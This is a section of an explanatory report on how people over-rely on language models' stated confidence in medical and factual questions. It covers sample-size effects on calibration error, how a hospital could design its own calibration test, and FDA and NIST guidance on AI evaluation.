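When a person makes the final decision, that person's confidence in the answer matters more than the model's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. US residents recruited online, most without expertise in the subjects, read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia, but all three models are now obsolete.

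| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy on MMLU. Their ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them spot mistakes.

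The "matched wording" columns cover explanations whose opening phrase, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", matched the model's internal probability. The gap was narrower for these explanations, but the figures are a best case. Participants saw the phrases regardless of the probability, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. They also used the same ratings to choose the cut-offs for a match. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.203, an improvement about half as large as the one in the table.

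The choice of questions probably made readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from.

Better-matched wording didn't help participants answer the MMLU questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that the model may be wrong is of little use to readers who can't find the answer another way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar earlier result, in which confidence scores made users' trust better calibrated but their decisions no more accurate.

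In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

The harm depended heavily on the sources. When a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because a wrong answer with a plausible source may be harder to reject on its merits. Trusting the sources was also reasonable in general, since the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of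 the others.

Chanda and colleagues' study does not replicate the earlier one, because it didn't ask physicians for probabilities. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) is no closer to a replication. Its physicians ranked a wrong answer from OpenAI's o3 as the one they would most rely on in 49 cases, and in five cases they did not rank a correct one first. But an answer can rank first simply because the alternatives look worse.

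Clinics can't assume that a model's ordinary wording conveys its confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to MMLU questions were wrong, and Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however strongly they worded their answers. Yeh and colleagues note that readers also attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Stating confidence as a number avoids that problem, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that users may trust a precise number too much. Finding out whether they do requires testing the confidence display on the people who will use it and counting how often it leads them to abandon a right answer.

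### How many questions a test needs

Small tests make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, about 80% of its answers are right, and a hospital sorts 200 of them into ten equal groups by confidence. Each group has 20 answers. The model should get 16 of them right, but by chance it will get 14 in one group and 18 in another. ECE counts both as errors. With $n$ questions, $M$ groups and accuracy $a$, chance alone produces an ECE of about

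$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)M}{n}},$$

or about 7 points here. The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, that a perfectly calibrated model would show at 80% accuracy.

| Questions | Ten groups | Five groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

If the hospital splits its 200 questions equally among four specialties, each has only 50. With ten confidence groups, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 13 points in each specialty, and the differences between specialties would be mostly noise. The hospital can reduce the noise by collecting more questions or using fewer groups. A single group is the least noisy, but it lets overconfidence on some questions cancel underconfidence on others.

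A simulation accounts for chance better than subtracting 7 points from the result, because chance adds much less to an ECE when the real gaps are large. The hospital takes the model's actual confidence scores and marks each answer right or wrong at random, so that an answer at 80% has an 80% chance of being marked right. It then calculates the ECE and repeats both steps a thousand times. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated ones, the test has found no clear evidence of miscalibration.

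*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) found that every method of estimating ECE was unreliable on very small samples, but many gave similar results on samples larger than 300. An interval around the estimate helps, but the usual method of resampling the same answers doesn't remove the bias, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains. That paper also shows that grouping can make the error look too small as well as too large. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an interval designed for the squared version of ECE.

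For a clinic with a fixed confidence cut-off, a 95% interval for the accuracy of answers above it is simpler and more useful. If 47 of 50 such answers are right, accuracy is 94%, but the interval runs from about 84% to 98%, so the clinic can't yet claim at least 90% accuracy. If 282 of 300 are right, accuracy is still 94%, but the interval narrows to about 91% to 96%, which supports the claim.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) shows why calibration should be broken down by type of case, and how little a small group of cases can prove. The model was mildly underconfident overall, but on moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting information, its confidence averaged 72.8% and its accuracy was 44.4%. That gap would be dangerous if it were real, but there were only nine such cases, of which the model got four right. The 95% interval for accuracy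 runs from about 19% to 73%, which just includes the average confidence, so perfect calibration is still barely possible. The result justifies testing another hundred such cases before drawing a conclusion about the model's calibration on dementia.

### A test for one field

The test questions should come from real use. A hospital could take every tenth question its doctors ask over a month, selecting them before anyone sees the model's answers. This keeps the routine questions that filtered benchmarks leave out. The hospital should keep the doctors' wording and not add answer options that the doctors wouldn't have. If the finished product will search documents, the test version should too, because retrieval can change both accuracy and confidence.

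Specialists then need to check the reference answers without seeing the model's answers, which could sway them. Two can work independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Some real questions have no agreed answer. The hospital should report these separately instead of forcing a verdict, and treat high confidence from the model on them as a warning sign.

The results should cover both calibration and discrimination, because neither can substitute for the other. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) notes that clinical reporting guidance already requires this distinction. If a clinic uses a confidence cut-off, the report should also give the share of questions above it and the accuracy of those answers. The clinic must choose the cut-off, and fit any recalibration rule, on different questions from those in the final test. Otherwise it will choose whatever happened to work on the test questions.

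Results by subfield show whether overconfidence in one area offsets underconfidence in another in the combined result, as can happen between law and cardiology. The hospital should choose the subfields in advance. If it checks 20 and reports only the worst, that subfield will have been selected partly by chance.

Running a general benchmark with the same prompt and confidence signal can also help identify the cause of miscalibration. Suppose the model is overconfident by 20 points in cardiology. If it is equally overconfident on general questions that it gets right about as often, the likely cause is the prompt or the model's general tendencies, and a new prompt might reduce the overconfidence on both sets. If it is overconfident by only 5 points on those general questions, the cause is probably in the cardiology questions or their answer key. Published general results can't replace this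 comparison because they may come from a different prompt, and changing the prompt can alter confidence more than changing the subject does.

The last requirement is to repeat the test when the model changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* limits its conclusions to the recorded versions of its models, since an update can alter both answers and calibration. A hospital should record the version, prompt and settings, and keep a private set of questions to rerun after each update. It will need to revise the reference answers when medical practice changes. It should also add new questions, because doctors may ask different ones once they know what the model can do.

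### What official bodies ask for

The FDA, the main US regulator of medical devices, published draft guidance on devices that use AI in January 2025. The agency asks manufacturers for confidence intervals on all performance estimates and for results in important subgroups, because good results in some groups can hide poor ones in others. It also asks them to explain any calibration of the model's output and describe any differences between the tested and released versions. The measures it suggests for a device's label include AUROC and positive predictive value, but no calibration error. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, which resembles accuracy above a cut-off.

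The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, deals with calibration more directly. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that works for device makers, lists ten areas that testing could cover. One is calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, where false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. Manufacturers would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, and could repeat the tests after a change. One option, "shadow deployment", would supply the kind of questions a calibration test needs, because the system handles real cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care.

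The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would gather far more real questions than any advance test, but the first patients could be harmed by overconfidence that the advance test had missed. These ideas are not binding, and the FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments were due by 19 October. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

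Rules for medical devices don't help a law office that uses a general chatbot. The closest official work comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may misstate the uncertainty in those results and confuse different kinds of performance. In August, NIST asked for comments on a draft method for organizations to design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The office would still have to supply the legal questions, the checked answers and its own judgment of how serious a mistake would be.
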